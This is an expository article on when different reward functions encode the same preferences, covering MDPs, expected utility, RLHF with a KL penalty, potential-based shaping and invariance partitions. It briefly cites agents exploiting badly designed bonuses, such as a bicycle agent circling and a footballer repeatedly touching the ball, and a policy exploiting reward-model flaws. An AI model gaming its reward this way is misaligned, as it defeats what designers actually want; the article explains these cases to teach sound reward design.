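# Equivalence classes of reward functions and the choice of a representative

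## Reward functions, policies and rewards that say the same thing

A reward function assigns numbers to the behaviour of an artificial agent, with higher numbers for better behaviour. Two reward functions can assign quite different numbers and still encode the same preferences, just as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. People chose the zero point and the size of a degree on each scale, and such choices rest on human consensus rather than facts about nature, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. An object at 60 °C is therefore not twice as hot as one at 30 °C, an example from the Encyclopedia's *Measurement in Science*. In Fahrenheit, the same two objects are at 140 and 86 degrees, so one number is no longer double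 the other. The conversion does preserve the order of temperatures and the ratios of differences between them. For example, the step from 20 to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20 °C, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit, at 36 degrees against 18.

In the 1940s, the psychophysicist S. S. Stevens turned this into a classification, sorting scales by the changes they can undergo without losing empirical information. Values on an interval scale such as Celsius can be multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. Values on a ratio scale such as Kelvin, which has a natural zero, can only be multiplied by a positive number. Values on an ordinal scale such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness can undergo any transformation that keeps their order. We can ask which changes a reward function can undergo too, but first we need a setting in which its numbers have some effect.

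### Markov decision processes

The usual setting is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decisions. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to the next state. Their reward, r(s, a), depends on the state and the action. A slightly more general form, r(s, a, s′), also depends on the next state, and averaging it over the possible next states gives a reward of the form r(s, a).

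A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of all rewards along the way, with later ones discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Because γ is below 1, the sum stays finite even if the process never ends. Rewards matter up to roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is about ten steps when γ is 0.9. For a given policy, the value V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return when the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better or worse action a is than the policy's ordinary behaviour in that state. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state, and at least one always exists in processes with finitely many states and actions.

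A robot has two battery chargers, one slow and one fast. At the slow charger, it can stay for a reward of 1 per step or cross to the fast charger for a reward of 0 on that step. At the fast charger, it stays forever and receives 2 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of being at the fast charger is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. From the slow charger, crossing immediately is worth 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18 and staying forever is worth 10, so the best policy is to cross. Staying one more step before crossing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2, so the advantage of staying for that step is 17.2 − 18 = −0.8.

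Now multiply every reward by 3 and add 5.

| Under the best policy | Original rewards | Rewards × 3, plus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying at the slow charger | 1 | 8 |
| Reward for crossing | 0 | 5 |
| Reward at the fast charger | 2 | 11 |
| Value of the fast charger | 20 | 110 |
| Value of the slow charger | 18 | 104 |
| Advantage of one more step at the slow charger | −0.8 | −2.4 |

Each value has tripled and then increased by 50, because an extra 5 per step adds up to 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. The advantage has only tripled, because the 50 appears in both Q and V and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Crossing is still best, by the same margin when measured in the new unit.

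Changing the discount factor γ can change which policy is optimal, so any comparison of two reward functions must use the same γ for both. With the original rewards and γ = 0.4, for example, staying forever is worth about 1.67 and crossing about 1.33, so the robot should stay.

### Equivalence classes and the uniqueness of expected utility

An equivalence relation describes when different objects agree in some stated respect. Every object is equivalent to itself; if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a; and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. Such a relation divides a collection into equivalence classes, with each object in exactly one class. For example, the fractions 1/2, 2/4 and 50/100 are in the same class under the relation "equal in value". A representative is a member chosen to stand for its class, such as 1/2, the fraction in lowest terms.

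The robot's two reward functions belong to one class under the relation "has the same best policies". One way to pick a representative is to shift and rescale each function so that its smallest reward is 0 and its largest is 1. Both functions then become the same one, which gives 0.5 for staying at the slow charger, 0 for crossing, and 1 at the fast charger. The relation has to be chosen before the representative, because "has the same best policies" and "ranks all policies in the same order" can sort the same reward functions into different classes.

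Economists faced the problem of choosing a zero and a unit well before machine learning researchers did. If a person chooses only between outcomes that are certain, the choices reveal only the order of the person's preferences, and any numbers in that order will fit. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, recounts that Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices under uncertainty reveal more. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

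Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning outcomes with stated probabilities. It assumes that a person can compare any two lotteries and that the person's preferences are never circular. It also assumes that if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. The last axiom, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change their order. Given these axioms, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes this function as "unique up to positive affine transformation", which means that every other function with this property equals a·u + b for some positive a and some b.

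One half of the uniqueness claim is quick. The expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b, and so the order of the lotteries cannot change. For the other half, take a best outcome, a worst outcome and one in between, and look for the gamble between best and worst that the person finds exactly as good as the middle outcome for certain. Suppose it is a 70% chance of the best. Then every utility function that fits must satisfy

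u(middle) = 0.7 · u(best) + 0.3 · u(worst).

The same procedure places every other outcome on the scale between u(worst) and u(best). Only those two values are left to choose, and choosing them sets the scale's zero and unit. The 0.7 is a ratio of utility differences, so it doesn't depend on that choice, just as ratios of temperature differences are the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A policy in a Markov decision process is also a lottery. It gives a probability to each possible trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions), and the return plays the part of utility. The fit is imperfect because the theorem adds the constant b once to each outcome, here a whole trajectory, whereas a reward function assigns a reward at every step. Adding 5 to every step left the ranking of the robot's policies unchanged only because all its trajectories are equally long. Suppose the robot could also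 switch itself off, for a reward of 0 on that step and nothing afterwards. Under the original rewards this is a poor choice from the slow charger, 0 against 18. If we subtract 3 from every step, switching off is worth −3 and crossing is worth 18 − 30 = −12, so the robot should now switch itself off. Step-by-step rewards also allow much the same total to be divided among the steps in many ways, which the theorem does not cover and which potential shaping, the subject of the next section, uses. Finally, a given environment makes only some of the conceivable lotteries available, so two reward functions may rank the unavailable ones differently and still rank every policy alike.

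### Language models trained on human preferences

Unlike in the robot example, nobody knows how to write down rewards for the helpfulness or tone of a chatbot's answer, so developers infer them from people's choices using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks RLHF into three steps: train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, which usually also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but according to Lambert it still dominates the part that deals with human preferences.

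A human preference comparison gives little information about reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. In the survey's notation, the question is the prompt x, GPT-4's answer is the preferred response y_w, and Flan-T5-XXL's answer is the less preferred response y_l. The comparison contains no scores and doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was.

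To get from such choices to numbers, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. With equal rewards the choice is a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training then looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, by minimizing the average over all comparisons of

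−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

If a reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the rejected one, its loss on that comparison is about 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is about 2.13.

Unlike in expected utility, the unit is fixed here, because doubling every difference in reward would change a predicted preference probability of 73% to 88%. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proves that, for a single set of responses, two reward functions give the same preference probabilities if and only if they differ by a constant. The unit depends on the assumed logistic curve, though, and a researcher who assumed a curve twice as steep would fit the same data with differences half the size. The zero can still be chosen freely, and separately for each prompt, because people compare only responses to the same prompt.

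The last step is to train the policy. Simply maximizing the learned reward is risky: as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from where it started and exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting. For each prompt they maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses y from the policy π. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it stood before this step, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy among the kinds of responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single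 high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, put both terms of the objective under one logarithm. The objective then equals β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π∗). The policy has no influence on the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals π∗. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

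In an invented example, the reference model answers the question about the president with "Zuma" 60% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 40% of the time, and the rewards for these answers are 0 and 1. The best policy then answers "Ramaphosa" about 45% of the time when β is 5, about 83% when β is 0.5, and nearly always when β is 0.1. Doubling both rewards has the same effect as halving β. Unlike the robot's best policy, this one therefore depends on the unit of reward, unless β is scaled by the same factor.

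Both settings nevertheless fit in one framework. The prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, and the episode ends after that action. Liu and colleagues describe this as a contextual bandit. There are no later rewards to discount, so the return of a response is its reward. The value of a prompt is the average reward of the policy's responses to it, and the advantage of a response is its reward minus that average. Prompts arrive independently of the model's earlier responses, so the policy has no effect on which prompts it receives.

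Adding a constant to all of the robot's rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, would not change its best policy, as long as it had no off switch. A language model's reward can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt without changing the best policy, but with β fixed, it can't be rescaled. When two reward functions assign different numbers, which differences reflect different preferences, and which are only differences in notation?

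## Potential-based reward shaping

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where the potential Φ is any function that gives each state a number. This can change the reward of almost every step without changing an agent's preferences. Researchers developed it because the natural reward for a task often arrives too rarely to learn from.

### Sparse rewards and bonuses that backfire

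A robot rewarded only in the far corner of a large grid has to find that corner by chance before any action looks better than another. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) compares this with teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A trainer who waits for the whole performance may never give a reward, so the trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up. Psychologists call this shaping. In reinforcement learning, reward shaping means adding rewards that guide the agent towards the task.

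A dog trainer can keep adjusting the rewards as the dog improves, but this is less practical with a robot. If the bonuses stay in place, the agent may collect them instead of doing the task. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Parr gives the example of a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball and may touch it over and over without ever trying to score.

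Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such bugs to bonuses that do not come from a potential. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on their paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move to the right, a step right and a step back left earn 2 − 1 = 1 together. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this forever earns more than the reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each move to the left fixes the problem, because the round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the bonus.

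### Why the best policies stay the same

The first half of the theorem by Ng and colleagues is that potential shaping never changes which policies are best, whatever the original reward and the environment. To see why, write out the shaped return of a trajectory that starts in s₀:

[r₀ + γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, the shaped return is

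original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The middle term shrinks to zero if the process never ends, γ is below 1, and Φ is bounded. The shaping then contributes only −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it is already in s₀ when it makes its first choice. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain the name by comparison with physics, where the potential energy needed to travel between two points depends only on the points, not the path.

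Averaging over the randomness in the environment and the policy gives, for every policy,

V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a state, so the best action is still the best and the advantages Q − V don't change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, since a policy whose value falls 0.1 short of the best still falls exactly 0.1 short after shaping.

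The same result follows from the Bellman equation, which describes the best Q-values by looking one step ahead:

Q∗(s, a) = E[r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q∗(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation. The result is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) in place of Q∗(s, a). According to *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, Porteus had established a similar result in 1975, well before the work on bicycles.

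Consider a chain of three states, s₀ → s₁ → goal, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. All other rewards are 0. Choose the potentials Φ(s₀) = 0.2, Φ(s₁) = 0.5 and Φ(goal) = 0. The shaped rewards are then

- from s₀ to s₁: 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.25
- from s₁ to the goal: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5

The agent now gets a reward of 0.25 for its first step. Its return from s₀ falls from 0.9 to 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.7, a drop of Φ(s₀). If the agent can also wait at s₀ or step back from s₁, the returns from s₀ along paths that include these moves drop by the same amount.

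| Behaviour from s₀ | Original return | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the goal | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Wait one step, then go | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Go to s₁, step back, then go to the goal | 0.729 | 0.529 |
| Wait forever | 0 | −0.2 |

By contrast, with a plain bonus of 0.5 for every arrival at s₁, going straight to the goal is worth 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Shuttling between s₀ and s₁ forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 2.63, so the agent never reaches the goal.

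Parr mentions that people sometimes leave out the discount inside the shaping term, which can change what the agent does. Suppose the agent can also wait at s₁, and a designer sets Φ(s₁) = 20. Without the discount, waiting adds 20 − 20 = 0 and moving to the goal gives 1 − 20 = −19, so the agent waits forever. With the discount, each step of waiting gives 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, and waiting forever gives a discounted total of −20. Moving to the goal still gives −19, so it is better by 1, as it was under the original reward.

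The theorem does not cover learning speed, which depends on the potential. The ideal potential is V∗, the value of each state under the best policy. In the chain, V∗ is 0.9 at s₀ and 1 at s₁. With V∗ as the potential, each step along the direct route has a shaped reward of 0, waiting at s₀ gives −0.09 and stepping back from s₁ gives −0.19, so the agent can tell a good step from a bad one immediately. A designer who knew V∗ would already have solved the problem, so in practice people use estimates.

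In one experiment that Klassen presents, an agent crossed a grid with a reward of −1 per step, and each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. An attempt to approach the goal therefore gained roughly 0.8 of a step, and the researchers used minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8, as the potential. In a second grid, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags already collected. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* reports that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time. Parr warns that a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but it does not change which policy is best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting the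 Q-values at the potential Φ.

### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

The second half of the theorem covers every other bonus F(s, a, s′). If F is not potential shaping, adding it changes the best policies for some environment and original reward. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) state a strong form of this result, in which, for some reward and environment, none of the best policies remains best after F is added.

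A short argument shows why, at least for processes that never end. Suppose that F, discounted and summed, gives every policy the same total from state s in every environment. Call this total −Φ(s). An agent that takes action a and lands in s′ receives F(s, a, s′) immediately and a total of −Φ(s′) from then on, so

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′).

Rearranging gives F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so F is potential shaping. Any other F must therefore give two policies different totals in some environment. (If every state offers at least two actions, the totals cannot agree within each environment and differ only between environments, because changing where one action leads makes no difference to a policy that never takes it.) In the environment where the totals differ, let the original reward be −F/2. Adding F turns it into F/2, which reverses every comparison between policies, so the best policies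 become the worst.

Multiplying all rewards by 3 is not potential shaping either, and it never changes the best policies. It isn't a counterexample, though. Tripling a reward adds twice that reward, so the added term is different for each original reward, whereas the theorem is about a single F that has to be safe for all of them. Gleave and colleagues combine the two kinds of change. They call two bounded reward functions equivalent if

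R_B(s, a, s′) = λR_A(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for some positive λ and some bounded Φ. To get back from R_B to R_A, divide by λ and shape with −Φ/λ. The members of such a class have the same best policies for all starting states and all dynamics, that is, wherever the agent's actions may lead.

The claim about other bonuses depends heavily on the words "in every environment". According to the paper's abstract, other changes may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP", and knowing the environment is such an assumption. In the chain, for example, we could subtract 5 from the reward for every step the agent waits at s₀. No potential produces this penalty, but going straight to the goal is still best. Now suppose that s₁ leads to a pit instead, with a reward of −1 for falling in. Under the original reward, the agent should wait forever, because waiting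 returns 0 and falling in returns −0.9. With the penalty, waiting forever returns −50, so the agent should walk into the pit.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much the reward can change in a single known environment without changing which actions are optimal. We can assign each state any new value, choose rewards so that the originally optimal actions achieve that value on average, and let all other actions fall short by any amount. Potential shaping is the special case in which the other actions fall short by the same amount as before.

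Ng and colleagues assumed that any action could lead from any state to any other, so their proof does not cover a designer who knows that some transitions are impossible. In a grid, for example, a designer may be unsure where the walls are but sure that the robot can't jump from one corner to another. Jenner and colleagues proved that such knowledge doesn't make any other bonus safe, as long as the environment meets a much weaker condition. Whenever a state can lead to two different next states, it must be possible that two different actions lead to them, so that the agent might be able to choose between them. Ordinary grids meet this condition.

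### Constant shifts and the end of an episode

Adding 5 to every reward of the robot with the two chargers left its best policy unchanged. This was potential shaping too, with the same potential in every state. If Φ(s) = c/(γ − 1) everywhere, then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = (γ − 1) · c/(γ − 1) = c.

For c = 5 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −50, and subtracting it raises every value by 50, as it did for the robot. Gleave and colleagues therefore need no separate term for constant shifts in their definition of equivalence. If γ is 1, a constant potential cannot shift the reward, because γΦ − Φ is then 0. Adding a constant at every step forever would also make the return infinite.

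The derivation assumed that the process never ends. When the robot had an off switch, subtracting 3 from every step made it switch itself off. This subtraction corresponds to a constant potential of −3/(0.9 − 1) = 30. In a process that stops after N steps, the telescoping sum leaves the remainder γᴺΦ(s_N), which is 0.9 × 30 = 27 for a robot that switches off on its first step. Only policies that use the switch receive a remainder. Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each transition subtracts the potential that the previous one added, and no transition follows the final one to subtract what it added. If the off state has potential 0 instead, switching off gives 0 − 30 = −30 and crossing to the fast charger is worth −12, so the gap is 18, the same as under the original rewards.

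*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which nonzero potentials at terminal states mislead the agent. From a state with potential 0, the agent can reach goal g₁ for a reward of 0 or goal g₂ for a reward of 100. If the potentials are 1000 at g₁ and 10 at g₂, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. With γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the agent picks the wrong goal, as it does for every γ above 10/99 (about 0.1). Setting the potential of every terminal state to 0 solves the problem. Leaving out the shaping reward on the final step, which Grześ had suggested earlier, does not, because the states just before the goals can also have misleading potentials.

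With discounting, even a single goal can make shaping change which policy is better. If the goal in the three-state chain has a potential of −10, going straight there returns 0.9 − 0.2 − 8.1 = −7.4, while waiting forever still returns −0.2. Without discounting, a single end state that every policy eventually reaches would leave the same remainder for all of them, so their ranking would not change.

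Many training runs also stop after a fixed number of steps, wherever the agent is. Grześ treats the state at the cut-off as terminal for that run and sets its potential to 0, but lets the same state keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it. Setting the final potential to 0 offsets any rise or fall in potential earlier in the run.

A leftover term can also remain in a process that never ends, if the potential is unbounded. Jenner and colleagues imagine an agent at position 0 on an endless road, who can set off in either direction but never turn back. For any choice of rewards on this road, there is a potential whose shaping rewards match them. For example, the shaping could reward every step to the right and no steps to the left. Adding such rewards can change which direction is best, and the theorem does not apply because γᵀΦ(s_T) need not shrink to zero.

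### Potentials that depend on actions or on time

Advice often concerns actions rather than states, such as "turn left at this junction". Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, describe an extension that Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan proposed in 2003. The potential depends on both state and action, and the shaping term is

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

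where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum telescopes as before, but it now leaves −Φ(s, a), and the agent does choose a. In the charger example, the Q-values at the slow charger were 18 for crossing and 17.2 for staying one more step. Suppose the potential is 5 for crossing from the slow charger and 0 for everything else. The Q-values of the same policy become 13 and 17.2, and staying looks better.

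To choose correctly, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before it compares actions. The shaped reward function therefore can't simply replace the original, as it can in ordinary shaping. An agent trained on the shaped rewards without this correction could learn the wrong behaviour.

Potentials that change over time need no correction of this kind. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee holds if the shaping term is

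γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent is in s. The number added on arrival in a state is then the same number that the next step subtracts, so the terms still cancel. The return from state s at time t drops by Φ(s, t), which is the same for all actions. *Reward Shaping* proves this for a process with a fixed last step by working backwards from the end: if the values at time t + 1 have dropped by the potential at t + 1, the shaping term makes the values at time t drop by the potential at t.

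Dynamic potential-based advice combined both extensions. It was meant to let people give any advice in the form of a reward, from which the agent would learn a matching potential while learning the task. The original paper argued that the Q-values would shift only by the initial potential Φ₀(s, a), so setting it to 0 would make a correction unnecessary. Behboudian and colleagues showed that this was wrong, because summing the shaping rewards from time t onwards leaves −Φₜ(s, a), the negative of the potential that the agent has learned by then. This can differ between actions even if every potential started at 0.

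The original experiments had not revealed the problem because they used good advice. In a 20-by-20 grid, for example, the goal was at the bottom right and the advice rewarded moves right or down. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the faster learning there, but also showed that advice could make the agent settle on a worse policy. They derived the missing correction, which restored the guarantee, but with it good advice no longer sped up learning. Their alternative biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice instead of changing the reward, and gradually reduces this bias to zero.

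## Equivalence depends on what the reward is used for

Potential shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the Q-values but never changes the best policies. A reward function and its shaped version are therefore interchangeable for finding the best policy, but not for computing Q-values. Skalse and colleagues built on this observation to develop a general framework that also covers the data from which people infer rewards.

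### Data sources, uses and refinement

Let f be any rule that computes something from a reward function, such as its Q-values, its best policies, or the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another. The rule divides all reward functions into equivalence classes, where R₁ and R₂ are in the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Skalse and colleagues call this division the invariance partition of f. If f describes a source of data, reward functions in the same class cannot be distinguished with any amount of that data. If f describes a use of the reward, they all serve that use equally well.

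Whether a data source f is good enough for a use g depends on how the two partitions fit together. We write f ⪯ g if, for all R₁ and R₂,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Every class of f lies inside a single class of g, so f is at least as fine as g, a relation mathematicians call refinement. For example, a date of birth determines the year of birth, but not the reverse. If f ⪯ g, then whichever reward function a learning algorithm picks from those that fit the data, g returns the same result as for the true one. Otherwise, some two reward functions fit the same data perfectly but lead to different results.

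Anything computed from f has equivalence classes at least as coarse as those of f. If the Q-values leave the reward too ambiguous for some purpose, so does every policy computed from them. When neither of two data sources refines the other, combining them narrows down the reward further than either does alone. These comparisons apply to the ideal case of unlimited data generated as the algorithm assumes.

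### Five ways to be equivalent

Besides shaping and scaling, the framework needs one more change to a reward function. Suppose the floor between the robot's two chargers is slippery, so that an attempt to cross succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot at the slow charger. The original reward for an attempt is 0 either way. Now make it −1 for arriving and +4 for slipping back. The average is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0, as before, so no policy gains or loses anything. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. Two reward functions differ by S′-redistribution if

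E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

for every state s and action a, where S′ is the next state that the environment produces. Transitions with probability 0 don't count towards the average, so their rewards can change by any amount.

When the environment is fixed and the agent can reach every state, the rules below go from finest to coarsest. Each row also allows all the changes in the rows above it.

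| What we compute from the reward | Changes that leave it the same |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Any change to transitions that never happen |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state |
| Softmax policy | Shaping with any potential, and S′-redistribution |
| Ordering of all policies | Multiplication by a positive number |
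| Set of best policies | Any other change that keeps the same actions best in every state |

In the "noisy" comparisons, the probability of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference in returns, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If fragments can have any length, people can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, and the preference probability then determines that transition's reward exactly. If people compare full trajectories, shaping lowers every return by the same Φ(s₀), so the comparisons stay the same, but S′-redistribution changes them because a trajectory includes whether the robot arrived or slipped.

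Noiseless comparisons contain less information than noisy ones because they give only the order of the returns, whereas a noisy judge's error rate also shows how far apart two returns are. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 2 under one reward function and 0, 1 and 10 under another. A judge who never errs ranks them the same way under both. But a gamble with a 30% chance of the best trajectory and a 70% chance of the worst is worth 0.6 under the first reward function and 3 under the second, so it is better than a guaranteed middle trajectory only under the second. Noiseless comparisons are therefore not always enough to find the best policy in an environment with chance events.

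A softmax policy takes better actions more often but gives every action some probability. One kind maximizes the expected return plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. If the bonus has weight 1, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q includes future bonuses, and the value of a state is

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

with the sum running over the actions. Take the robot on a dry floor again, with its original rewards. Crossing has a Q-value of 18 and staying has 1 + 0.9V, so V = log(e¹⁸ + e^(1 + 0.9V)), which gives V ≈ 18.55. The robot therefore crosses with probability e^(18 − 18.55), about 57%, at each step.

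Shaping lowers both Q-values by the same amount, so the 57% doesn't change. Tripling all the rewards raises it to about 91%, so the softmax policy depends on the unit of reward, as it does under a KL penalty. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants the ordering of policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a researcher who assumes the wrong weight for the entropy bonus infers a reward that is wrong only by a positive factor. It proves the same for Boltzmann-rational policies, another kind of softmax policy, which uses the ordinary Q-values of the best policy. Assuming a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities is not harmless in this way.

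### When two rewards order policies alike

The fourth row of the table comes from a theorem by Skalse and Abate. In a given environment with finitely many states and actions, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and S′-redistribution.

None of these changes affects how policies rank by expected return. S′-redistribution leaves each policy's expected return unchanged, shaping shifts them all by the same amount, and scaling multiplies them all by the same positive factor.

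To see why nothing else is allowed, describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. The expected return is the sum of each reward times its entry in the list, so it is a linear function of the list. The lists of all policies form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two lists is also the list of some policy. Two linear functions that order such a set alike can differ only by a positive factor c and a constant, for much the same reason that expected utility is unique up to its zero and unit. The difference D = R₂ − cR₁ then gives every policy the same expected return. Under D, all actions in a state must be equally good, because otherwise some policy could gain by switching. If V(s) is their common value,

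E[D(s, a, S′)] = V(s) − γE[V(S′)].

The right-hand side is the average of a shaping term with potential Φ = −V. Subtracting this term from D leaves a remainder that averages to zero for every action, so the remainder is S′-redistribution.

Sharing the best policies is a much weaker condition than ordering all policies the same way. Suppose the robot at the slow charger can also stand idle, for a reward of 0 per step. Under the original rewards, crossing is worth 18, charging slowly forever 10, and idling forever 0. If we change the reward for slow charging from 1 to −1, these become 18, −10 and 0. Crossing is still best, but the other two have swapped places. Skalse and Abate show that such pairs of reward functions exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. This matters when training stops before finding the best policy, as it often does. For this reason,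 Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to preserve the whole ordering.

It also limits what a researcher can learn from watching a perfect agent. The agent's choices show that crossing is best, but not whether slow charging is better than idling. If two actions tie for best and the agent only takes one, an observer can't tell that the other is just as good.

The theorem is about one environment at a time. A stricter requirement is that two reward functions rank all lotteries over trajectories from the same starting state the same way, including lotteries that no policy could produce. Skalse and Abate prove that equivalent reward functions can then differ only by shaping and positive scaling, the two changes that Gleave and colleagues use to define equivalence. Requiring the same ordering of policies in every environment is slightly weaker. Suppose a single action in a single state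 earns 1 if it leads to one place and 0.5 if it leads to another, and all other rewards are 0. Swapping the 1 and the 0.5 is neither shaping nor scaling, but in any one environment the action's average reward is positive both before and after the swap. The swap therefore acts like multiplication by a positive number, and the policies keep their order.

### Comparisons of clips of equal length

Skalse and colleagues left open what happens when people compare only trajectories of restricted length. Frye and Feige (2019) had already described one consequence in *PARENTING*. Suppose people always compare two clips of T steps each and prefer the one with the larger sum of rewards. Adding a constant a to every reward adds aT to both sums, so their difference stays the same. A reward function and its shifted versions therefore fit the comparisons equally well, however many clips people judge.

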